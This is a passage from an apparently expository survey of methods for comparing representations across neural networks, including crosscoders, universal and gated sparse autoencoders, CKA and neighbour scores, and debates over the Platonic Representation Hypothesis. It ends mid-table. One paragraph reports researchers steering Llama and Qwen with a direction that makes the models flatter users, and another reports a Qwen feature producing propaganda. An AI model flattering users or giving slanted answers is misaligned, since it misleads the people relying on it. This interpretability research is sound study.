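Matching single units finds no useful match when one network represents a feature in one unit and the other spreads it over many. Suppose the first network has n uncorrelated features of equal variance, one per unit, and the second applies a rotation that mixes them all equally. Each unit in the second network then has an absolute correlation of 1/√n with each unit in the first. This correlation is 0.71 for two features, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for a hundred. A linear map would still recover every feature exactly.

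Duplicate neurons cause the opposite problem. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons in GPT-2 medium that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. If another network has only a few such neurons, most of the 105 can't have a mutual nearest neighbour when K = 1, even if their correlations are high.

Unmatched neurons may therefore still represent shared features. The procedure also considers only MLP neurons, so it can't detect shared computation in attention. But the matched neurons seem unusually important. When Dravid and colleagues switched off the 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that had a match in GPT-2, predictions worsened much more than when they switched off equally many unmatched neurons from the same layers.

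## One dictionary for several architectures

Matching starts from units or features that each model already has. If a feature in one dictionary has no match in another, the models may differ, or the two dictionaries may divide similar activations differently, as two dictionaries trained separately on the same model often do. Training one dictionary on several models at once removes the matching step, because a feature has the same index in every model. But the training method can make features look more shared, or more exclusive, than they are.

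### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a sparse autoencoder that reads and rebuilds several sets of activations together. The sets can come from different layers or different models. For models m with activation vectors hᵐ, the crosscoder computes a single code f and decodes it separately for each model:

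f = ReLU( Σₘ W_encᵐ hᵐ + b_enc )

ĥᵐ = W_decᵐ f + b_decᵐ

Training minimizes

Σₘ ‖hᵐ − ĥᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖

where dᵢᵐ is the direction of feature i in model m. The vectors hᵐ can have different lengths, so the models can have different architectures. A feature has one activation for each input but can point in a different direction in each model. If its direction has zero length in one model, the feature contributes nothing there and counts as exclusive to the other.

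Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive group had 4,000 to 5,000 features, most of them hard to interpret. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts behind these few thousand features in a new way.

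### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues found that the penalty on direction lengths can produce exclusive features that aren't really exclusive. This can happen in two ways.

The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept contributes a to a model's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs s of it. Minimizing (a − s)² + λs gives s = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model is reconstructed with strength 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept too.

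The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. A single shared feature adds f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) to the sparsity penalty, and two exclusive copies add f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖, which is the same amount. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared version.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and found the multiple of its contribution that best fitted the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model, then divided the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near zero means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one that it is equally present in both. They computed separate ratios for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, which let them tell splitting from shrinkage. For Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the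 usual penalty labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most of them failed the test.

They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK does not directly push weak directions to shrink, and two copies of a concept take up two active features instead of one. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the test.

These features also helped to explain the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the predictions with those of the ordinary chat model. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by how exclusive to the chat model they appeared, judging by the lengths of their directions. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap between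 the two models and the bottom half closed 6%. For features trained with the usual penalty instead of BatchTopK, this ranking did not identify the ones that mattered.

Some chat-specific features are real, including several connected with refusals and one that fires when the user states something false. However, Minder and colleagues can't tell whether chat training created a feature or only changed which inputs an old one fires on, so the question raised by Galichin and colleagues' work on feature drift remains open.

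Crosscoders can also miss features that really are exclusive to one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, most of its features will be shared, and an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be worth keeping. In their comparisons of real models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic.

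The number of exclusive features is a poor measure of how much two models differ, because errors can occur in both directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made exclusive features more interpretable by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and giving the shared ones a weaker sparsity penalty.

### Llama and Qwen

Most work with crosscoders has compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use them on language models with different architectures. They compared the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching stretches of text. They divided the dictionary's 131,072 features in advance into features exclusive to Llama, features exclusive to Qwen and shared features. The crosscoder uses a model's exclusive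 features to reconstruct only that model's activations.

To test the shared partition, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without the crosscoder. They selected the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter its users in much the same way. The original direction had a cosine of at most 0.38 with any single feature, so the crosscoder hadn't simply learned a flattery feature. This is good evidence that the features used in the translation correspond across the two models, though it isn't much evidence about the rest of the shared partition.

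One of Qwen's exclusive features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Steering Llama with a translated version of the direction had almost no effect. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. The Qwen feature appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, and the Llama feature appeared in two of the three.

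Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Because the researchers fix the size of the exclusive partitions in advance, training can fill them even if the models differ very little. In artificial data with known concepts, the divided dictionary found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend it for finding candidates that need further tests. They also stress that an exclusive feature is a direction with no linear counterpart in the other model, and that the other model may still represent the concept.

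### Universal sparse autoencoders

A crosscoder adds together the contributions of all the models before computing its code. It therefore can't show whether a feature would fire on one model's activations alone. The universal sparse autoencoder, from Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, computes the code from one model at a time. Each model i has its own encoder and decoder, but all the codes use the same list of features:

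z = TopK( W_encⁱ (hⁱ − bⁱ) )

ĥʲ = Dʲ z, for every model j

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors for all the models:

L = Σⱼ ‖hʲ − Dʲ z‖

Encoding and decoding every model at every step would take too much memory and computation, and training on random pairs of models converges slowly. Thasarathan and colleagues use a compromise:

1. Choose one model at random, such as SigLIP.
2. Encode a batch of its activations.
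3. Decode the codes into activations for every model.
4. Add up the reconstruction errors.
5. Update SigLIP's encoder and decoder, and leave the others unchanged.

On a SigLIP step, DINOv2's decoder stays fixed, so SigLIP's encoder has to learn codes that this decoder can already use. Training therefore brings the models into agreement mostly by adjusting their encoders.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on the last layers of three vision transformers, using ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP from images and captions, and the third model, which they call ViT, from ImageNet's class labels. The features include the colour yellow, thin wiry objects, bolts, dog faces without the eyes, and the faces of animals in a group.

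### How evenly the features fire

To measure how widely the models share a feature k, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often it fired in each of the M models. If pᵢ is the share of those activations that came from model i, the firing entropy is

FEₖ = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

A feature that fires equally often in all three models scores 1. A feature that fires equally often in two and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or 0.63, and a feature found in only one model scores 0. The scores peaked at 1, with more than 1,000 features, and again at about 0.6, with features that favour two of the models. Very few features scored below 0.2.

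Firing entropy doesn't show whether a feature fires on the same patches in each model. A feature could fire on 1,000 patches of sky in DINOv2 and 1,000 patches of grass in SigLIP and still look balanced between them. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also counted co-fires, meaning patches on which a feature fires in all three models. For roughly the hundred features with the highest energy, which is the squared length of a feature's average contribution to the reconstruction, more than half of all activations were co-fires. The share fell gradually for features with lower energy. Overall, it was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP.

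The number of co-fires correlated with energy at 0.63, and at 0.89 among features with more than 1,000 co-fires. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal. But co-fires and energy both increase with how often a feature fires. Suppose two features are equally strong when active, and 30% of each one's activations are co-fires. If one fires on 1,000 patches and the other on 10,000, the second has ten times as many co-fires and, because energy is squared, a hundred times as much energy, although it's no more universal. The falling share of co-fires down the ranking is better evidence for their conclusion, because it corrects for how often a feature fires.

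"Important" here also refers only to a feature's energy, which measures how much the feature helps to reconstruct activations. A feature with high energy may have little effect on the model's later computations.

### Overlap with separate dictionaries

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on each model and matched its features one to one with the universal ones. They counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the universal features, 23% had a match in the SAE for SigLIP, 26% in the one for DINOv2 and 38% in the one for ViT. Random vectors with the same mean and variance as the separate dictionaries produced no matches. The overlap was greater among the 1,000 features with the most co-fires, where the average cosine similarity was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP.

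They suggest that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training misses. But an unmatched feature could also come from the random seed, since Paulo and Belrose's SAEs differed widely even on the same model. To find out how much of the difference comes from joint training, one would have to train a second ordinary SAE on each vision model and compare it with the first.

### Features specific to DINOv2

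Thasarathan and colleagues found that several of the few features with low firing entropy fired only for DINOv2, and many of these responded to geometry. Some fired for lines converging on a vanishing point. Others fired for scenes tilted to the left or right, groups of objects at different depths, ground sloping uphill, the top faces of boxes, the corners of box-shaped objects, or the rims of domes.

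DINOv2's training may explain these features. It rewards the model for giving similar representations to different crops of a picture and for filling in hidden patches, and representing perspective should help with both. SigLIP's own features often combined an object with writing. One fired for both star shapes and the word "star", as one might expect from a model trained on captions.

The researchers selected these examples by hand. A feature missing from one dictionary may still be present in the model, as with the Brazil feature that DINOv2 seemed to lack. The loss also favours features that help reconstruct the activations of all three models, which may be one reason so few are specific to one model.

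### Forcing the models to use the same features

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) makes every model activate the same features for the same image, which a universal SAE does not require. Each model's encoder gives every feature a score. SPARC adds up the scores across models and selects the k features with the highest totals. Each model keeps its own activation strengths for those features.

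Suppose k = 1 and there are three features. Model A's scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and model B's are 0.2, 1.6 and 0.1. On its own, A would choose the first feature and B the second. The summed scores are 2.2, 3.1 and 0.1, so both models use the second feature, with strengths of 1.5 and 1.6.

The loss also measures how well each model's code reconstructs the activations of every other model. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on Open Images, using activations from DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders. For each feature in each model, they counted the labels of the 50 examples with the strongest activations, then compared the counts between models with a version of intersection over union.

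| Method | Average overlap of labels |
|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.80 |
| SPARC without cross-model reconstruction | 0.73 |
| Separate choice of features for each model | 0.26 |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 |

The shared choice of features accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and part of that improvement follows from the design. A feature can fire for DINOv2 or CLIP only on images where the summed scores select it, so its strongest examples in both models come from the same pool. The score shows that SPARC's features are convenient to label once and use for all the models. It is weaker evidence that the models had the same features to begin with, since model A in the example would have chosen differently on its own.

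The comparison may also be unfair to the universal SAE. The one Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained on their data explained only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's activations from DINOv2's own codes, while Thasarathan and colleagues reported 77%. The two studies used different images and sizes of DINOv2, but such a large gap suggests that the method needed more adjustment to the new data.

SPARC's shared feature selection makes each model's reconstruction of its own activations somewhat worse than selecting features separately for each model. It also leaves about 16% of the features permanently inactive when combined with cross-model reconstruction.

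A shared dictionary lets a model be used for tasks it wasn't trained for. DINOv2 was trained without text, but Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared its codes with CLIP's codes for class names and used the result to locate objects in photographs. The regions they found had an average IoU of 0.143 with the correct outlines, versus 0.157 using CLIP's own image and text vectors.

### A gate between shared and private features

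Universal SAEs and SPARC give a feature the same index in every model, but each model's decoder gives it a separate direction. Zhu and Luo (2026) argue in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* that this aligns only the labels of concepts. Their gated bottleneck SAE uses one encoder and one shared decoder for all the models, plus a private decoder for each.

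The activations first go through a fixed random projection, which gives every model vectors of 768 numbers. The common encoder turns each vector into a code z with at most 32 active features out of 6,144. Each feature j then has a gate gⱼ between 0 and 1, the same for all models and images, which divides its activation into a shared and a private part:

z_shared = g ⊙ z, z_private = (1 − g) ⊙ z

ĥᵢ = D_shared z_shared + Dᵢ z_private

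Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ĥᵢ approximates model i's projected activations. A feature with activation 2 and a gate of 0.9 sends 1.8 to the shared decoder and 0.2 to the private one.

The loss has four parts. The first measures the error of the full reconstruction. The second measures the error with the shared decoder alone, which stops the private decoders from doing all the reconstruction. The third rewards similar shared codes for the same patch in different models, and the fourth pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. Zhu and Luo found that giving more weight to the second part made it harder to match images between models, while increasing the weight of the third made reconstruction worse.

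They trained the system on ImageNet with the same types of model that Thasarathan and colleagues used. DINOv2's private features again emphasized geometry, so two different methods led to the same conclusion about what distinguishes it, although both rely on selected examples.

### What the reconstruction scores compare

Zhu and Luo compare their method with the two earlier ones by R², the share of variance that a reconstruction explains. For cross-model reconstruction, they report 0.20 for the universal SAE, 0.41 for SPARC, and about 0.54 for their own shared dictionary. They acknowledge that these figures are only roughly comparable, and the difference between them is large.

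| Method | Decoding a model's own code | Decoding another model's code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE for one model | 0.71 | – |
| Universal SAE | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| SPARC | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gated bottleneck SAE, both decoders | 0.60 | – |
| Gated bottleneck SAE, shared decoder only | 0.54 | – |

The figures of 0.20 and 0.41 measure how well a code computed from one model, such as SigLIP, rebuilds the activations of another, such as DINOv2. The 0.54 measures how well the shared decoder rebuilds DINOv2's activations from DINOv2's own code, an easier task on which the earlier methods scored 0.61 and 0.55. SPARC's 0.41 is harder to interpret because the activations being rebuilt normally help determine which features are active.

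The shared decoder can score well without the models sharing any features, for example if each model used a different third of its features. This is a real concern because the random projections leave the models' activations in unrelated orientations. If all three models gave a patch the same shared code, the decoder would have to approximate three vectors, on average at right angles to each other, with a single vector. If the three have equal length, the best approximation is their mean, which leaves (4 + 1 + 1)/9, or two thirds, of each one's squared length unexplained. R² could therefore average at most about a third. The reported 0.54 is higher, so the models' shared codes must differ considerably.

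Zhu and Luo also tested whether the shared representation helps find the same image in another model. They took the shared reconstruction of an image from one model and searched for the most similar reconstruction from another. This worked up to a hundred times better than searching with the projected activations, which did no better than chance.

But random projections are a weak baseline because each model has its own. The third coordinate for SigLIP is unrelated to the third coordinate for DINOv2, so comparing the vectors directly would fail no matter how much the models had in common. When Zhu and Luo trained a linear layer to align the representations, the right image ranked first 96% of the time with the same projections and 99% of the time with the shared reconstructions. The projected activations evidently already contained most of the information needed for matching.

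Without that extra training, the shared space is only loosely aligned. In a version with four models, the right image ranked first among some 5,000 about 3% of the time. Chance would give 0.02%, so the codes share some information, but far less than one would expect from a common dictionary.

### Reusing the dictionary on CLIP

The most direct test of reuse is to apply a finished dictionary to a model that was not used to train it. Zhu and Luo did this with CLIP's image encoder. They froze the common encoder, the gates and the shared decoder, then used CLIP's activations to train a linear adapter, which replaced the random projection, and a private decoder for CLIP. Training converged in four or five passes through the data.

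On CLIP, the shared decoder alone reached an R² of 0.48 or 0.50, depending on how much weight the loss gave it. That is nearly as high as its average of 0.54 on the three original models. Adding a private decoder trained specifically for CLIP raised the total to 0.83. The private decoder has 6,144 directions of 768 numbers each, or about 4.7 million new weights.

The total is suspiciously high, since it exceeds both the 0.60 for the original models and the 0.71 for an ordinary SAE. The adapter may explain this. In training, the reconstruction target is the projected activations, which for CLIP are the adapter's output, so the adapter can reduce the error by discarding whatever the dictionary can't rebuild. If Zhu and Luo also scored the reconstruction against the adapter's output, the adapter could have discarded some of CLIP's original information without lowering the R². Scoring it against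 CLIP's original activations would rule this out.

The adapter also makes the 0.5 hard to interpret. It can rotate and stretch CLIP's activations to fit the frozen dictionary, and this might work even if the dictionary contained no shared concepts. It would help to repeat the test with two controls, a frozen dictionary of random directions and one trained on a single model. If either also reached 0.5, the original result would be evidence about the adapter more than about the dictionary.

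As with fine-tuned models, good reconstruction doesn't show that the feature labels still apply. Zhu and Luo didn't report whether the labelled features fire on the same things in CLIP. Checking a sample of them on CLIP's activations would take little effort and would test the labels directly.

CLIP is also a fairly easy new model to test, because SigLIP, one of the three original models, learned from images and captions in much the same way. Zhu and Luo used ImageNet throughout, so the test changed the model but not the kind of photograph.

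Thasarathan and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping their three models and changing the photographs. They took the universal SAE trained on ImageNet and, without further training, applied it to photographs of textures (DTD) and celebrity faces (CelebA). The table shows the R² for each model.

| Model | ImageNet | Textures | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
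| ViT | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The dictionary lost little for DINOv2 and more for ViT, the only one of the three trained on ImageNet's class labels. Some features also kept a recognizable meaning. For example, one that responded to animals' lower jaws in ImageNet responded to human jaws in CelebA, so the label "animal jaw" would be too narrow.

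## Comparing whole layers between models

A shared dictionary takes a lot of training, and it can create some of the agreement it is supposed to detect. Researchers can instead compare whole layers without matching their units. They run the same inputs through both models and check whether inputs that have similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in the other. This works even if the layers differ in width.

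### Two ways to score a pair of layers

Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit of the first layer, and let Y be the same for the second layer. Subtract the mean from every column. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, is

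CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is another way to get the same number. For each model, compute the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives an n × n table of similarities, and take the cosine between the two tables. A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional.

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses less information. For each input i, list the k inputs closest to it in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and average the share that appears on both lists:

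mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose three models each place four photographs in a layer with two units.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | (5, 1) | (1.1, 1) | (0.95, 1) |
| Second dog | (5, −1) | (1.1, −1) | (0.95, −1) |
| First car | (−5, 1) | (−1.1, 1) | (−0.95, 1) |
| Second car | (−5, −1) | (−1.1, −1) | (−0.95, −1) |

In model A, the dogs are 2 apart and the nearest car is 10 away. In model B, the dogs are still 2 apart, but the nearest car is 2.2 away. For every photograph, the other three are in the same order of distance in both models, so mKNN is 1 for any k. CKA is below 1 because the relative distances differ. YᵀX has 22 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator of CKA is 22² + 4² = 500. The denominator is 100.08 × 6.28, or about 628, which makes CKA 0.80.

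CKA can also be high when mKNN is low. In model C, the nearest car is 1.9 away, so every photograph has a different nearest neighbour than in model B. With k = 1, mKNN between B and C is 0, although their CKA is 0.99.

### Changes that leave the scores alone

| Change to one layer | CKA | mKNN |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Same | Same |
| Rotating the axes | Same | Same |
| Multiplying all activations by one positive constant | Same | Same |
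| Stretching some directions more than others | Changes | Can change |
| Changing the distances but not their order | Can change | Same |

Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA, a score that changes when some directions are stretched. They prove that a score unaffected by any invertible linear map gives the same result for any two full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. They also argue that the scale of a direction is meaningful, since the activations of networks trained from different random weights vary most along similar directions. CKA identified corresponding layers in such networks where earlier scores had failed. When it compared networks trained on different datasets, it found that their early layers were similar but their later layers were not.

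Because both scores ignore rotation, a high score doesn't show that two layers share the same units. When Zhou and colleagues rotated AlexNet's fifth layer, it lost 80% of its unique concept detectors, yet both CKA and mKNN between the rotated layer and the original are exactly 1. The numerator of CKA adds up the squared dot products between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. If each of 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance has one perfect match, the squared correlations add up to 100. After a rotation that spreads the units evenly, each of the 10,000 pairs has a correlation of 0.1 or −0.1, and the squares still add up to 100.

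### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things, as models see only images and texts. The hypothesis holds that better models recover more of the reality behind this data.

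Huh and colleagues base their evidence mostly on mKNN. They compared 78 vision models on photographs of scenes and grouped them by how well they did on a standard set of other visual tasks. The better models shared more neighbours with one another. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. CLIP, which learned from captions, shared more neighbours with language models than other vision models did, but fewer after it was fine-tuned on ImageNet classes. Huh and colleagues also cite Rosetta neurons and model stitching as signs of convergence.

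They suggest three causes:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten, so models that learn more tasks have fewer options left.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, two large models are more likely to reach it, while two small ones may settle on different approximations.
- **Simplicity.** Networks favour simple solutions among those that fit the data, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

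The first two causes aren't enough if many representations are equally good. When the output is a linear function of the last layer, the output weights can undo any invertible linear change to that layer, just as with the residual stream. No amount of data or number of tasks can then determine which version a network learns. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tested this in a toy case with linear autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and rebuild it. Without a penalty on the weights, CKA fell short of their strict criterion for agreement in all 48 pairs of runs at every finite sample size. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so favors simplicity, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples on.

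Huh and colleagues are also more specific about where models might be heading. For some idealized models that learn by contrasting pairs, the dot product of two inputs' vectors approaches a constant plus their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, x′) = log [ P(x, x′) / (P(x) P(x′)) ]

This is high when two things occur together more often than chance would predict. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) doubt that this can explain convergence in general. The probabilities may differ between datasets and between images and text. And a vector of a few thousand numbers can reproduce such a table for billions of inputs only if the table has a simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does. It is also unclear how the result applies to models trained to predict the next token.

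### Calibrating against shuffled data

Unrelated layers can get a high CKA score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models might seem to converge when they don't. Wider layers are more likely to correlate by chance, and deeper models provide more pairs of layers from which to pick the best score. The paper also proposes a correction.

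1. Score every layer of one model against every layer of the other, and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, in the same way for all its layers, so that a picture's activations now face those for some other picture's caption.
3. Score all the layers again and keep the highest score. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
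5. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Shi and colleagues give the average score for a single pair of layers after shuffling. With n inputs, mKNN averages k / (n − 1), regardless of layer width. CKA averages √(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1), where PR(X) and PR(Y) are the two layers' participation ratios, which measure how many directions each layer's activations effectively vary along. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with d coordinates of equal variance, the average CKA is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 coordinates, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192, while the average mKNN with k = 10 is 0.01 in all three cases. Real layers vary along fewer directions than random vectors, so their CKA baselines are lower, but those baselines can still rise with model size.

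Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 of the Wikipedia pictures and captions. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which also depends on the whole arrangement of inputs, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while that for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only small distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the models seem to place the same inputs near each other but not at the same distances.

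They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. This changes the original claim less than it seems, because Huh and colleagues already relied on mKNN and, as Bangachev and colleagues point out, reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

### Calibrating a maximum

Shi and colleagues object that the correction can remove a real trend. Suppose a small model's best raw CKA with a vision model is 0.60 and its threshold is 0.50. A larger model's best raw CKA is 0.70, but one very high-dimensional layer raises its threshold to 0.65. The calibrated scores are 0.20 for the small model and 0.14 for the larger one, so the larger model seems to agree less with the vision model. The layer that raised the threshold need not be the one that produced the best score.

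They measured the trend in four families of language models as the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Trend in the highest CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that whether models converge globally remains an open question.

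That seems right, but their results don't show that global convergence is happening. They used only three model sizes each from LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, although they had predicted that it wouldn't. So the order of these two steps isn't the only problem.

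The way activations are prepared can reverse the result. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each vector to length one. With clipping, BLOOMZ's middle layers showed rising trends in both CKA (0.70) and mKNN (0.84). Without it, both trends were falling (−1.00 and −0.92). mKNN is much less sensitive to width than CKA, but its trend still depended on this preprocessing choice.

### How close is a neighbour?

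An mKNN score also depends on the number of inputs. For a photograph of a dog, the ten nearest neighbours among 256 photographs may be other dogs, while the ten nearest among a million may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of inputs unless k grows in proportion, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

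Shi and colleagues repeated the test with captioned photographs. With k = 10, the median score for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 for 256 photographs to 0.0085 for 16,384. At the larger size, the two models shared fewer than one in a hundred neighbours. The score expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement rose from about twice the chance level to fourteen times. When k was a fixed fraction of the number of photographs, the scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other. Much of the drop therefore comes from a change in what counts as a neighbour. Still, more than 90% of the neighbours differed even with 256 photographs, where the score was highest.

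Some pairs of models behave differently. The score for two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed barely changed as the number of photographs increased, and the score for pairs of vision models fell slowly. Fine distinctions seem to carry over much better between similar models than between vision models and language models.

### Relations, distances and attributes

The Aristotelian view rests on comparing a local score that ignores distances with global scores that use them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores differ both in scale and in whether they use distances. For a global score that ignores distances, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the least total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in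 common.

On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap survived calibration and generally grew with model size, much as mKNN did. You and colleagues then counted each shared link or neighbour at less than full weight if its length differed between the models:

weight = exp( −|log D_A − log D_B| / t )

Here D_A and D_B are the two distances, each divided by a typical distance in its model, and a smaller t makes the penalty stricter. At t = 0.1, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39. At this setting, neighbour agreement fell to 39% of its original value and tree agreement to 35%. Any penalty lowers the scores, but a stricter penalty also made them grow less with model size, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations at both scales, but much less on distances.

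The evidence for the global half of this conclusion is weak. Shi and colleagues prove that a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example with dogs and cars, such links make up two of the three. In real vision–language pairs, they made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the global score mostly measures nearest neighbours again. In nearly all pairs, the trees shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but these links showed no established trend with size.

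Shi and colleagues arrange all these scores in a single hierarchy, which they call a lattice. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on their order, which implies agreement on every input's neighbours, but neither implication works in reverse. Agreement on the order of distances also implies agreement on spanning trees, which sits on a separate branch. Two models can therefore pass one test and fail another without the studies contradicting each other.

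The training objective alone can make models agree on neighbours but not on distances. In a small theoretical model, Shi and colleagues prove that two common contrastive objectives lead to the same order of distances but different distances. If one gives the squared distance D, the other gives 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a setting of the objective. The second formula compresses large distances, so the neighbours agree perfectly while CKA stays below 1. This doesn't seem to explain the Aristotelian pattern in real models. In pretrained vision–language pairs, transforming one model's distances in this way explained about 0.1% or less of the mismatch beyond what a straight-line fit did. The rest of the mismatch is disagreement about which inputs are closer.

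Bangachev and colleagues try to explain the agreement between models with an idea closer to the dictionaries of earlier sections. They suppose that each input has a short list of attributes, and that a model represents it as a sum of the attributes' directions plus noise. Two inputs that share many attributes will be neighbours in any good model, but the distance between them also depends on how strongly each model weights each attribute, so models should agree on neighbours but not on distances.

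One study trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on each of 30 sets of representations, including ones from text, image and caption-trained models, and compared mutual k-nearest-neighbour agreement (mKNN) before and after encoding. The sparse codes usually agreed more than the original activations, especially between images and text. Most of the exceptions were pairs of the same type. Subtracting each model's average activation also increased agreement for every pair. Standard sparse autoencoders subtract a learned constant before encoding, so part of their gain may come from that subtraction. Comparing the sparse codes with centred activations would show how much of the gain depends on the dictionary.

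They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. This held when they compared only words of the same type or words that form a single token. Like the labels and dictionaries discussed earlier, agreement between two models depends partly on the choice of test inputs.

### Untrained models with higher scores

None of this shows that learning produced the agreement. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. As a baseline, they also compared random-weight versions of the 14 smaller models.

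| | CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours |
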